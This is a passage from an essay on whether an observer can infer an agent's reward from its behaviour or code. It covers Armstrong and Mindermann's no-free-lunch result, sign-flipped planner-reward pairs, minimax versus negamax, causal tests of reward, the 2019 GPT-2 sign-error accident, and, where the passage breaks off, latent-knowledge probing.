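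We could also limit the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone, but every degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward, so it would pass one of those tests. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could still use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. None of these measures helps much to determine the sign of an ordinary pair, because negating a number takes almost no time and barely changes the complexity of the planner or the reward.

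### What they conjecture

Neither proposition shows how complex the intended pair is, meaning the pair that matches human judgement about what a person wants and where he goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is far more complex than the simplest compatible pair, but they present this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

One of these arguments is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each kind of good and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality are contingent. They vary between cultures and between people in the same culture, and a person's assessment of his own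 values can change with the order of the questions. So anyone who settles on one decomposition is adding information that is not in the policy. The last argument is that people have looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences for thousands of years and haven't found one.

Critics of the paper have replied that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce a person's policy, because the policy is very complex too. If so, the shortest program for π would work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward. The indifferent planner needs a program for π, so it would contain the intended pair and be slightly longer. This is consistent with Proposition 7, which shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity but doesn't show that one of them reaches it.

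The best answer to this relies on biases. The intended pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short, whereas the degenerate pairs give a regret of 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. So a program for the intended pair must hold enough information to reconstruct both the policy and a very long list of errors.

The answer works only if no short program can compute the list of errors from the policy. If the shortest program for the policy does run on a planner and a reward, anyone who had that program could read the errors off it. So the biases argument assumes what the critics deny. People have long failed to find a simple recipe, but this is only weak evidence for the conjecture, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. A recipe can be short even if nobody could carry it out, as with "Find the shortest program for this behaviour and split it into a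 planner and a reward."

The conjecture may well be true anyway. Brains did not evolve to be tidy, so it would be surprising if the shortest program for a person's behaviour had separate parts for what he wants and how he gets it. But the sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if a search did reach the intended pair, its negative would be close in complexity by Proposition 8.

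### How much ten bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that "complexity fails to distinguish between a reasonable human reward function and its negative". This is stronger than what they prove. Two pairs within c bits of each other can still differ in complexity, and under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a difference of a few bits makes the simpler pair several times more probable.

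Suppose the flipped pair is the original plus two negations, and each negation adds 5 bits. It is then 10 bits longer, so the prior odds against it are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The helper from the previous section, who loses 16 if she has the wrong sign, would have an expected regret of 16/1,025, or about 0.016, so she should go ahead. If the difference were 40 bits, the odds would be about a trillion to one, and the two pairs would still count as comparably complex with c at 40.

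The paper gives no figure for c. It calls a language reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough". A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had pointed out that a similar constant could be large and that the number of pairs counted among the simplest grows exponentially with it. The reviewer said the results would mean more with an upper bound on the constant.

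The critics also argue that the paper proves too much. We can add two cancelling negations to any theory. If the extra length didn't count, Occam's razor couldn't choose between a theory of the planets' orbits and the same theory with a double negation added. The degenerate pairs also have counterparts in physics. A physical theory applies laws to initial conditions to derive the history of the universe. Somebody could leave the initial conditions blank and write a "law" that lists the whole history, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the simplest theory. If such constructions prevent Occam's razor from identifying preferences, they should also prevent it from identifying physical laws.

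We want different things from the two kinds of theory, though. A physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, but an observer who can predict everything a person will do in every possible situation still doesn't know how to help him. The critics can answer that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and that a law which merely lists events gives absurd answers because it implies that everything would have happened regardless. This is fair, but physicists can often set up the other circumstances and look, whereas no experiment on behaviour can separate (p, R) from (−p, −R).

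A closer comparison is the sign of electric charge. Physicists call the electron's charge negative. If they had called it positive and reversed the sign of every other charge and every field to match, they would calculate the same forces. Nobody uses Occam's razor to find out which convention is true. Perhaps a decomposition is likewise a stance we take towards an agent to predict or serve it, and not a natural fact about the agent. Then the odds of 1,024 to 1 compare the lengths of two descriptions, but no further fact makes either one correct. If there is such a fact, the critics are right that 10 bits matter, and we need to know whether the shorter description is the true one.

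### Which sign is the extra one

The calculation assumed that the wrong description has the extra minus signs, which need not be the case. For example, two robots could each have a gauge for every option open to them. One robot's gauges show how much charge an option would add to its battery, and it takes the option with the highest reading. The other robot's gauges show how much damage an option would do, and it takes the option with the lowest reading.

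Each robot has a competent reading, on which it wants to gain charge or avoid damage and is good at it, and a perverse reading, on which it wants to lose charge or suffer damage and is as bad as possible at it. The table counts the negations in each reading for a language in which only one of "take the highest" and "take the lowest" is built in and the other must be expressed by negating the numbers.

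| Gauge shows | Built-in rule | Negations, competent reading | Negations, perverse reading | Prior odds at 5 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | take the highest | 0 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 for competent |
| damage | take the highest | 1 | 1 | even |
| charge | take the lowest | 1 | 1 | even |
| damage | take the lowest | 2 | 0 | 1,024 to 1 for perverse |

When the two readings have even odds, both come from the same program. The minus sign in "take the highest of minus damage" can be counted as part of the reward, in which case the robot maximises minus damage, or as part of the planner, in which case it minimises damage.

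Most programming languages express "greater than" and "less than" equally briefly, so the only difference in length comes from the negation in the reward. The odds are then 32 to 1 in favour of whichever quantity needs no minus sign. An observer who judged by length alone would conclude that the first robot wants charge and that the second wants to be damaged. She would make the same mistake about most of the controllers that engineers build, because control engineers usually write costs to be minimised. If a brain registers how bad each option is and picks the least bad, she would also be wrong about what its owner wants, at least if she used the brain's own code as her language.

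A sensible person would avoid this mistake by assuming that agents tend to get what they want, not by comparing the lengths of the descriptions.

More evidence corrects a misleading language in ordinary induction, but not here. Suppose a misleading language sets the prior odds at 1,024 to 1 against a true theory, and each observation is twice as likely on the true theory as on its rival. Ten observations make the odds even, and ten more make them 1,024 to 1 in favour. But the competent and perverse readings give every observation the same probability, so no amount of evidence changes the prior odds between them.

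### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that she cannot derive from observation. They note that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since the no-free-lunch result applies to people as well as machines, they infer that people must already share some normative assumptions.

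Asking an agent what he wants does not identify the right sign without a further assumption. A man who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" appears to be telling us that he values exercise and that watching television is a lapse. But speaking is behaviour, so his policy already includes that sentence. On the flipped explanation, he says the same thing because he chooses his words as perversely as he chooses everything else. To treat the sentence as evidence of what he wants, an observer has to make the normative assumption that people are usually honest and roughly right about their own wants.

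A very weak assumption is enough to settle the sign. Suppose that an agent gets more reward, by its own reward function, than it would by choosing at random. If the lever machine's reward is voltage, it gets 3, compared with a random average of 2, so this reading passes. If its reward is minus voltage, it gets −3, compared with −2, so this reading fails. The assumption also excludes the zero reward, which gives 0 either way, and −R_π, which gives −1 compared with −0.5. It doesn't exclude R_π, which gives 1 compared with 0.5. An observer who assumed nothing else would know that the machine isn't minimising its own reward, but she might still think that its reward is only for pulling whichever lever it pulls.

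The assumption can also be false. A man who gambles away his savings may do worse by his own standards than if he had chosen at random, and an observer who relied on the assumption would conclude that he wanted to lose the money.

To recover more than the sign, the observer has to assume more. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Rohin Shah about learning biases, points out that we can't simply write down how people fall short of optimal behaviour, because we don't know exactly how they do. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post that restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result, suggests giving an AI that already understands human concepts a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions. The reply was that it wouldn't, but that it would probably come closer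 than other approaches and that somebody might be able to refine it. Armstrong and Mindermann would like to assume as little as possible and infer the rest from data, because a helper with a wrong model of what people want can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

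## What the internal algorithm fixes

Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply to an observer who knows an agent's policy but can't see how the agent produces it. Many programs can produce the same policy, so an observer who also reads the program learns more. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to examine whether this extra information could include the sign.

### Alice's call

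Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, in which each player makes the best hand they can from two private cards and five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the two black tens, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Bob can beat this only if he holds the two red tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand). She calls.

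She may want to win money. But she may instead want Bob, and think that a big win would flatter him. In this hand, the reward for losing to Bob is the exact negative of the reward for winning money. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Alice acts rationally on whichever reward she has, given her estimate of Bob's cards. Her action then depends on the reward and the estimate together:

| | Expects to win | Expects to lose |
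|---|---|---|
| Wants money | call | fold |
| Wants to lose to Bob | fold | call |

According to *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, the call constrains the combination of what Alice believes and wants, but neither separately.

Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner turns one explanation of the call into the other, although neither involves an agent who chooses perversely. Whichever reward Alice has, expecting to lose makes her do the opposite of what she would do if she expected to win. So in this hand, her planner when she expects to lose is the negative of her planner when she expects to win. An ordinary mistake about Bob's cards is enough to produce a flipped explanation, so an observer can't dismiss all such explanations on the grounds that anti-rational agents are far-fetched.

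In practice, we would watch what Alice does at other times. If she glimpsed that Bob had a weak hand and still called, we would say she wanted money. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about a "non-human Alice", accepts this but points out that the inference relies on assumptions about how people work. An agent that is not human by our usual standards could want Bob and still act, in every situation, just like someone who wants money.

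### Reading Alice's program

Armstrong and Mindermann then give two programs that Alice might be running:

| Line | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take in Alice's cards, the board and Bob's behaviour | the same |
| 2 | P_win = card_estimate(Alice's cards, board) | P_win = player_estimate(Bob's behaviour) |
| 3 | if P_win > 0.5 | if P_win < 0.5 |
| 4 | call | call |
| 5 | otherwise | otherwise |
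| 6 | fold | fold |

The money program estimates Alice's chance of winning, P_win, from the cards. If Bob's hand is random, she wins in 989 cases out of 990, so P_win is 0.999, which is above 0.5, and she calls. The love program ignores the cards and judges Bob by his manner. He seems confident, so suppose P_win is 0.2, which is below 0.5, and she calls here too. The action is the same, but lines 2 and 3 seem to make clear that one Alice calls because she expects to win and the other because she expects to lose.

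These programs have different policies, so they don't yet show that code can reveal more than a policy. If Alice had two worthless cards and Bob were just as confident, the money program would fold and the love program would still call. An observer who could deal new cards could therefore tell the programs apart without reading their code.

For a fairer test, we need two programs that act alike on every hand. Suppose we change the money program so that line 2 computes 1 − card_estimate and line 3 calls if the result is below 0.5. It still calls with the same cards as before. The computer carries out the same steps whether line 2 names its result P_lose or P_win, but the name changes how a reader interprets the program. If the name is P_lose, the reader will conclude that Alice wants money and calls when she is unlikely to lose. If it is P_win, the reader will conclude that Alice wants to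 lose, and that she thinks strong cards are bad and weak cards are good.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the program helps only if we are confident that its variables and functions mean what their names suggest. They connect this to symbol grounding, the problem of what makes a symbol inside a system stand for something outside it. The problem is worse for people than for programs, because the parts of a brain don't come with names that suggest their meaning.

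Even accurate variable names don't determine what Alice wants. Suppose P_win really is her estimate of her chance of winning, and her program calls when it is below 0.5. Then she calls when she expects to lose. She could want to lose and be picking the option she likes best, or want the money and be picking the option she likes least. The "<" in line 3 could therefore belong to her reward or to her planner, and we can't tell which from the listing. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this question by assuming that Alice is rational given her estimate.

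Reading the program avoids the impossibility result, which treats all programs with the same outputs as equivalent. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* notes that direct access to an agent's internal model breaks this equivalence. But in discussing the non-human Alice, the same author adds that the method needs its own normative assumption, that the preferences in the agent's internal model correspond to its actual preferences.

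### What could justify a label

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* looks for features of a program that would support one reading of a variable over another. Its version of Alice combines two estimates:

P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂.

Here h₁ judges the cards, h₂ judges Bob's behaviour, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the cards. Suppose h₁ is 0.999 and h₂ is 0.2. The natural readings are as follows:

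| a | Calls if P_win is | P_win | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.5 | 0.999 | call | wants to win, expects to win |
| 0 | above 0.5 | 0.2 | fold | wants to win, expects to lose |
| 1 | below 0.5 | 0.999 | fold | wants to lose, expects to win |
| 0 | below 0.5 | 0.2 | call | wants to lose, expects to lose |

h₁ rises with the strength of Alice's cards relative to a random hand, so there is little doubt about what it measures. The meaning of h₂ is less clear, because we know only that it responds to how confident Bob appears. Perhaps Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, so that confidence from him means a weak hand. A low h₂ would then mean she expects to win, and the Alice in the second row would be folding in order to lose.

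Learning could help settle this. Suppose Bob behaves in a certain way and then shows his hand. If h₂ for that behaviour falls whenever his hand is better than Alice's and rises whenever it is worse, it would be natural to read h₂ as Alice's chance of winning. It would also help if h₂ rose when Alice's cards were better.

But an agent can also learn badly. The post's other example is Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin". Alice has a map of how closely Bob associates each pair of words, and she picks the word nearest to his clue. Her map wrongly puts "New York" nearest, perhaps because New York is on the coast, and each round of feedback moves the map further from Bob's real associations. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob or trying to lose with a good one. On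 this evidence, the post suggests, "Negative_Bob_wordmap" might be a better name for the map.

The post suggests looking at how the map fits into the rest of the program. If the map is part of a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, we may be able to say that she is trying to model him and failing.

This is good evidence that the map is about Bob, but weaker evidence that its sign is positive. A reversed map of Bob's associations would be just as closely connected to him as an accurate one. The rest of Alice's model seems to settle the sign, because it is roughly right and a single bad part therefore looks like a mistake. If we allowed that the whole model might be reversed, we could read every part of the program the other way round. To exclude this, we have to assume that an agent's beliefs are mostly true, which plays much the same role as the earlier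 assumption that agents tend to get what they want.

### Three kinds of access

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any situation, see what it does, and so learn its policy. With white-box access, the observer can follow the algorithm and see which parts feed into which, but the parts have no labels. Structured white-box access adds labels that explain what the parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". White-box access to Alice would show a number being compared with 0.5, but only structured white-box access would show that the number is her chance of winning.

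Even complete access to a policy doesn't determine the algorithm that produces it, because many algorithms fit the same policy. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between them. Many sets of labels also fit the same algorithm, even when it is fully known, and he thinks simplicity fails as a guide for choosing between those.

Armstrong's diagram of an agent shows why. Observations feed into two modules, which both feed into an action selector. We could label one module "beliefs" and the other "preferences", then swap the labels, and the diagram would still have the required shape because both modules have the same arrows in and out. The shape also doesn't determine how big each module is. We could shrink both modules until they only passed information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This is close to the indifferent planner, and Armstrong argues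 that it is simpler than a sensible division because we don't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that boundaries add little complexity and that dividing a system into modules often makes it much easier to describe. For example, hockey teams change ends for the second period. If we describe a team as a set of skills plus a target, we only have to change the target, whereas if we describe it as one long list of movements, we have to rewrite the whole list. The reply was that the division that gives the shortest description may not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. The commenter's example does show that a separate "preferences" module is useful when a system's direction can reverse while its skills stay the same.

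Armstrong proposes stricter requirements for each label. For example, preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs in response to new observations. This could rule out swapping "beliefs" and "preferences", but not a sign flip, because the negative of a preference changes exactly as slowly as the preference. To fix the sign, we would need a requirement that distinguishes a preference from its negative, such as his suggestion that shouting and a red face indicate anger.

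### Preferences that are nowhere in the program

Another commenter objected to the idea that there is a "preferences" module to find. Suppose the algorithm has parameters a, b, c and so on. Perhaps there is a function f such that

preferences = f(a, b, c, …),

but the agent never computes f. Only people who are trying to understand the agent do. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, and said that they might still turn out to be a natural way once somebody had defined them carefully.

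This objection is especially serious for the sign. No part of the lever machine holds a reward, so an onlooker calculates both "voltage" and "minus voltage", and the minus sign is part of the onlooker's description if the function is.

Some programs have no comparison to interpret. There are about 2.8 billion ways to deal Alice's two cards and the five shared ones. Somebody with enough storage could replace the money program with a table that lists "call" or "fold" for each deal. Alice would play exactly as before, without an estimate, a threshold or a ">". Anyone who thinks direction is a feature of the algorithm has to say either that this version of Alice has no direction, or that she inherits one from the program that filled in the table.

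A program can also contain preferences that are not its own. In the discussion of the non-human Alice, a critic pointed out that someone who models another person may be running a small copy of that person, including their likes and dislikes. An observer who found these in the modeller's brain could easily attribute them to the modeller. Programs that play board games also contain another player's preferences, because they choose moves by working out what the opponent would like to do next.

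### Maximising and minimising in a game tree

Suppose a program is playing a zero-sum game in which it can move left or right, and its opponent then has two possible replies. If the program moves left, the final position is worth 3 or 5 to it, depending on the reply. If it moves right, the final position is worth 2 or 9.

Minimax, a standard method, takes the lowest value wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever the program is to move. The opponent would answer a move to the left with 3 and a move to the right with 2, so the program goes left. Going right in the hope of getting 9 would be a mistake.

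Programmers often prefer a version called negamax, which scores each position from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Both players then maximise, and the program negates each score as it passes from one player to the other. The two methods agree because

max(a, b) = −min(−a, −b).

With a = −3 and b = −5, for example, both sides equal −3.

We can also build a mirror image of negamax in which both players minimise. It scores each position by how bad it is for the player whose turn it is, so the four final positions score −3, −5, −2 and −9 for the program.

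| Position | Minimax | Negamax | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| after left, opponent to move | min(3, 5) = 3 | max(−3, −5) = −3 | min(3, 5) = 3 |
| after right, opponent to move | min(2, 9) = 2 | max(−2, −9) = −2 | min(2, 9) = 2 |
| start, program to move | max(3, 2) = 3 | max(3, 2) = 3 | min(−3, −2) = −3 |
| Move | left | left | left |

All three versions choose the left move, and they would choose the same move in any other tree if they broke ties the same way. But minimax uses both "max" and "min", negamax uses only "max", and the mirror image uses only "min". An observer with full white-box access could see all of this and still not know whether the program was a maximiser.

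Deleting a minus sign, by contrast, changes the program's choice. If a programmer forgot to negate the scores at the start of the negamax search, the program would compare −3 with −2 and choose the right-hand move, which is best for its opponent.

### One algorithm or two

Whether the code settles the direction depends partly on whether minimax and negamax are the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a precise definition of "algorithm" on which two programs in different languages could express the same algorithm, while other programs that compute the same function would express different ones. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no definition can do this, and that questions about whether two algorithms are the same have no general answer.

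The strictest standard they consider is behavioural equivalence, which, despite its name, concerns what happens inside a program as well as its output. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from each state to the next. By this standard, minimax and negamax are different, because after the move to the left one stores 3 and the other stores −3.

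Blass and colleagues think that this standard is too strict to capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. With 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18, so this version finds the answer a step sooner than the usual one and never produces 12. People call all three Euclid's algorithm, although they pass through different numbers.

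If intermediate numbers can differ this much within one algorithm, a few minus signs shouldn't matter, and minimax and negamax could well count as the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues also say that a reasonable renaming of variables should not change an algorithm, though they allow exceptions for some purposes, such as names long enough to crash a real compiler. In Alice's case, changing P_lose to P_win is a renaming. If the algorithm is the same before and after, whatever made one listing look like a desire for money and the other like a desire to lose was not in the algorithm.

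They also discuss two programs, one that sorts numbers into increasing order and one that sorts them into decreasing order. We can say that the programs run the same algorithm and format the output differently, or that they apply the same algorithm to two different orderings of the numbers. On either description, one algorithm covers both directions, so the direction must come from something else, such as the ordering somebody supplies.

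Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two programs are the same algorithm depends on people's judgement and, above all, on their purposes. Someone fixing a bug in a negamax program needs to know where the minus signs are, but someone proving that minimax finds the best move can use negamax in the proof just as well. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, likewise calls the matter "really a subjective decision", and describes two extremes, one in which every program is its own algorithm and another in which all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm.

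At Yanofsky's strict extreme, direction can be a property of the algorithm, but knowing it is not very useful. Replacing negamax with its mirror image would turn a maximiser into a minimiser without changing the program's moves in any game, so someone trying to help or beat it would not need to know about the replacement.

On the loosest definition, an algorithm is just a policy, so reading the code does not help determine the sign of the objective.

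Intermediate standards face a further difficulty. We can convert minimax to negamax one position at a time, by replacing a single "min" with the equivalent "max" and its minus signs. We can then replace each "max" in the same way until only "min" is left. Each step looks like a trivial rewriting. If no step changes the algorithm, then the all-"max" and all-"min" programs are the same algorithm, and it has no direction of its own. If some step changes it, there should be a reason why that step matters and the one before it doesn't. Blass and colleagues describe similar chains between sorting methods, and use them to question whether being "the same algorithm" is a transitive relation.

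Each of the three programs optimises in the opposite direction from its model of the opponent. Reversing both directions changes nothing, but reversing only one changes how the program plays. For example, a program that modelled the other player as a partner would calculate a value of 5 for going left and 9 for going right, so it would go right. The algorithm therefore fixes the two directions relative to each other, even if it doesn't fix which part is the maximiser.

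### The sign error of 2019

Relative direction also explains the accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which taught a language model to write explicit text instead of happy text. The model was a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and its training was meant to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here r is the learned rating of y, a continuation of the opening passage x. The model in training writes y with probability π(y | x), and the original model would write it with probability ρ(y | x). The second term penalises drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

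The bug flipped two signs, and the formula shows which continuation each combination of signs would favour. Suppose there are three possible continuations. A happy one has a rating of 2 and a penalty of 1, a nasty one has a rating of −2 and the same penalty, and gibberish has a rating of 0 and a penalty of 10.

| Objective | Happy | Nasty | Gibberish | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rating − penalty (as intended) | 1 | −3 | −10 | happy |
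| −rating + penalty (both terms reversed) | −1 | 3 | 10 | gibberish |
| −rating − penalty (rating reversed) | −3 | 1 | −10 | nasty |
| rating + penalty (penalty reversed) | 3 | −1 | 10 | gibberish |

The model kept writing fluent English, which matches only the third row. This supports the earlier guess that one flip reversed all of R, which the paper also calls a reward, and the other restored the penalty. The first flip alone would have produced the second row, where gibberish scores highest.

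The paper's formula for the ideal policy shows why the English survived. When training works as intended, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Reversing only the rating changes this to ρ(y | x) exp(−r(x, y)/β). The factor ρ remains, so text that the original model would almost never have written is still very rare. The reversal changes which fluent continuations the policy favours. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write the happy continuation and the nasty one, and β is 2. The intended policy favours the happy one by exp(4/2), or about 7.4 to 1, and the reversed policy favours the nasty one by the same odds.

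Rewriting minimax as negamax is harmless because the sign changes cancel out. The change to the rating was not harmless, because the training procedure still maximised. If the programmers had negated all of R and also set the procedure to minimise it, they would have got the happy text they wanted. Because they negated only the rating, someone who read the training code and trusted the word "reward" would have misjudged what the model was learning to do.

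The paper also contains a sign slip that did no harm. Raters chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict their choices. The formula for this training, as printed, is

loss(r) = E[log (exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ)))],

where y_b is the continuation that the rater chose, the sum runs over all four, and E is the average over the raters' choices. A loss is something to minimise, but this quantity is higher for a better model. If the reward model rates all four continuations equally, it is log(1/4), or −1.39. If it rates the chosen one 3 points above the others, it is −0.14. Anyone who minimised the formula as printed would teach the model to give its lowest rewards to the text that raters liked best. The code evidently had the sign right, because raters preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.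 Readers can supply the missing minus sign because they know that the raters were choosing the text they liked, which neither the formula nor the word "loss" would have told them.

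## What intervening on an internal variable fixes

White-box access also lets an observer change a number inside a system and see how its choices change. This suggests a definition of reward that doesn't depend on names or on counting minus signs. An internal quantity that has a value for each option is a reward if raising its value for one option, with everything else kept the same, makes the system more likely to choose that option, and a cost if doing so makes the system less likely to choose it.

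### Testing a quantity and its negative

The lever machine has 3 volts on its left wire and 1 volt on its right wire, so it pulls the left lever. If we raise the right wire to 4 volts, it pulls the right lever instead. Raising it to only 2 volts would not have changed the choice, so the definition has to allow for increases that are too small to change it. Apart from those, extra voltage on a wire always favours that wire's lever, so voltage is a reward.

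Minus voltage is −3 for the left lever and −1 for the right. Raising the left lever's value to 0 means lowering the left wire from 3 volts to 0, and the machine then switches to the right lever. Minus voltage is therefore a cost, since raising it for the left lever made the machine stop choosing that lever.

Both original descriptions are still true. The machine maximises voltage, which is a reward, and minimises minus voltage, which is a cost. The definition rules out only the theory that minus voltage is a reward and the machine is as bad as possible at getting it.

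The definition also correctly classifies damage for the robot whose gauges show how much damage each option would do. Raising a gauge's reading makes the robot avoid that option, so damage is a cost. An observer who judged by program length would have concluded that the robot wanted to be damaged. In the game programs, the number minimax stores for the position after a move is a reward, because raising it makes the program more likely to choose that move. In negamax the stored number has the opposite sign, so it is a cost.

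For some systems, intervening on an internal variable doesn't establish whether they maximise or minimise. If a machine pulls whichever of three levers has the middle voltage, raising a lever's voltage can make the machine pull that lever, and raising the voltage further can make it pull a different one. The version of Alice that looks up "call" or "fold" in a table has no quantity to raise.

A more serious limitation is that beliefs can pass the test. If Alice wants money, raising P_win, her estimate of her chance of winning, makes her more likely to call. By this test, P_win is a "reward" for calling, although it is a belief. The test does show that she is drawn to winning, and if her program called when P_win was low, it would show that she was drawn to losing. But it doesn't separate what she wants from what she expects.

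### The price of the definition

If we raise an option's value, an anti-rational planner becomes less likely to choose it. The quantity is therefore a cost by definition, and a planner that picks the lowest cost is perfectly rational. This makes an anti-rational planner impossible, but only because we have agreed to describe it as a rational planner that minimises cost.

An agent with milder failings, such as overlooking an option, choosing noisily, or ignoring the distant future, can still respond in the right direction when we raise a value.

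Self-defeating behaviour is a less clear case. Suppose a student avoids working on an essay because she is anxious about it, and the more the essay matters to her, the more anxious she gets. Let her inclination to work be m − x, where m is how much the essay matters and x is her anxiety, which is normally twice m. If m rises from 1 to 2, x rises from 2 to 4, and her inclination falls from −1 to −2. This makes m a cost, though her friends would say she cares about the essay. If we instead hold x at 2 while raising m from 1 to 2, her inclination rises from −1 to 0, which makes m a reward.

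So the label depends on what "keeping everything else the same" includes. In the lever machine this hardly matters, because nothing lies between the voltage and the comparator. In a brain or a large program, an experimenter must decide which downstream effects to block, and this decision can reverse the sign.

### Reward as what an agent would endorse

On a rival view, an agent's reward is whatever the agent would endorse on reflection, regardless of what drives its choices. If a smoker wants to quit, strengthening his craving still makes him more likely to smoke, so the craving is a reward on the causal definition, and a helper who relied on that definition would buy him cigarettes. But he would gladly take a pill that removed the craving, so on the endorsement view he doesn't value satisfying it.

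The endorsement view allows for an anti-rational agent, whose choices all go against what it would endorse. But it implies that the lever machine has no reward, since the machine can't endorse anything. We also need a way to recognise endorsement, because the smoker's "yes" to the pill counts as approval only if his answers aren't reversed too. We could look inside his brain for a state that makes "yes" more likely, but this is the causal test again, applied to an answer instead of a choice.

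The causal definition is the useful one for predicting what a system will do after somebody modifies it. Endorsement matters more when the aim is to help a person.

### Whether a label matters

Leon Lang, Pope and Grietzer raise a similar question about reward in a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Reward is a signal that engineers use in training to strengthen whatever behaviour led to it. Lang imagined rewarding an agent for winning a board game in which other players cooperate only with nice players. The agent would learn to be nice, although the reward was only for winning.

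Quintin Pope replied that "the labels you assign your reward function do not matter at all". If the engineers replaced "win" with "win and be nice", every game would earn the same reward as before, since only nice players win, and training would not change. Pope concluded that what a reward is "about" has no basis in what its physical implementation does. Peli Grietzer answered that separating the reward from the environment still helps someone who wants to try different combinations of the two.

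Grietzer's answer reveals a weakness in Pope's example. If the engineers moved both reward functions to a game that nasty players could win, "win" would reward nastiness and "win and be nice" would not. The two labels correspond to different mechanisms that happen to give the same rewards in the original environment. "Reward" and "penalty" fit Pope's argument better, because if two engineers build the same circuit and only one calls its signal a penalty, no change of environment will make the circuits behave differently.

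Pope also points out that a training reward has no effect on an agent that never tries the rewarded action. An experimenter could therefore raise the reward for that action, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the signal was not a reward.

### A hidden unit with its sign reversed

Training sets the internal quantities of a neural network, so nobody labels them. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is symmetric, in that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

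Suppose a hidden unit, one between the inputs and the output, receives the lever machine's voltages. Its weights are 0.5 for the left wire and −0.5 for the right, so the total is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and its activation is tanh(1) = 0.76. An outgoing weight of 2 turns this into a score of 1.52 for the left lever. Now negate all three weights:

| | Incoming weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Score for left | Score if activation rises by 0.1 |
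|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.76 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| negated | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.76 | −2 | 1.52 | 1.32 |

The score is the same for these voltages and for any others, as long as we also negate any constant the unit adds to its total. A network with ten such units has 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions that differ only in these signs. Training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, so chance determines which version results.

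A positive activation therefore has no meaning by itself. The causal test still labels each unit, because raising the activation favours the left lever in the original and counts against it in the negated version. The label comes from the outgoing weight and describes how the rest of the network uses the unit.

Many networks lack this symmetry because they use a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Negating an input of 1 therefore changes the output to 0 instead of −1. But researchers often look for a quantity in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations, and every direction has an opposite that carries the same information.

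### A truth direction with two ends

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem when studying truth rather than reward. They wanted to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without using labels that mark which statements are true.

They began with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations for each version and subtracted the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the method wouldn't simply detect which word came last. They then trained a probe, a small function that converts activations into a probability, to minimise

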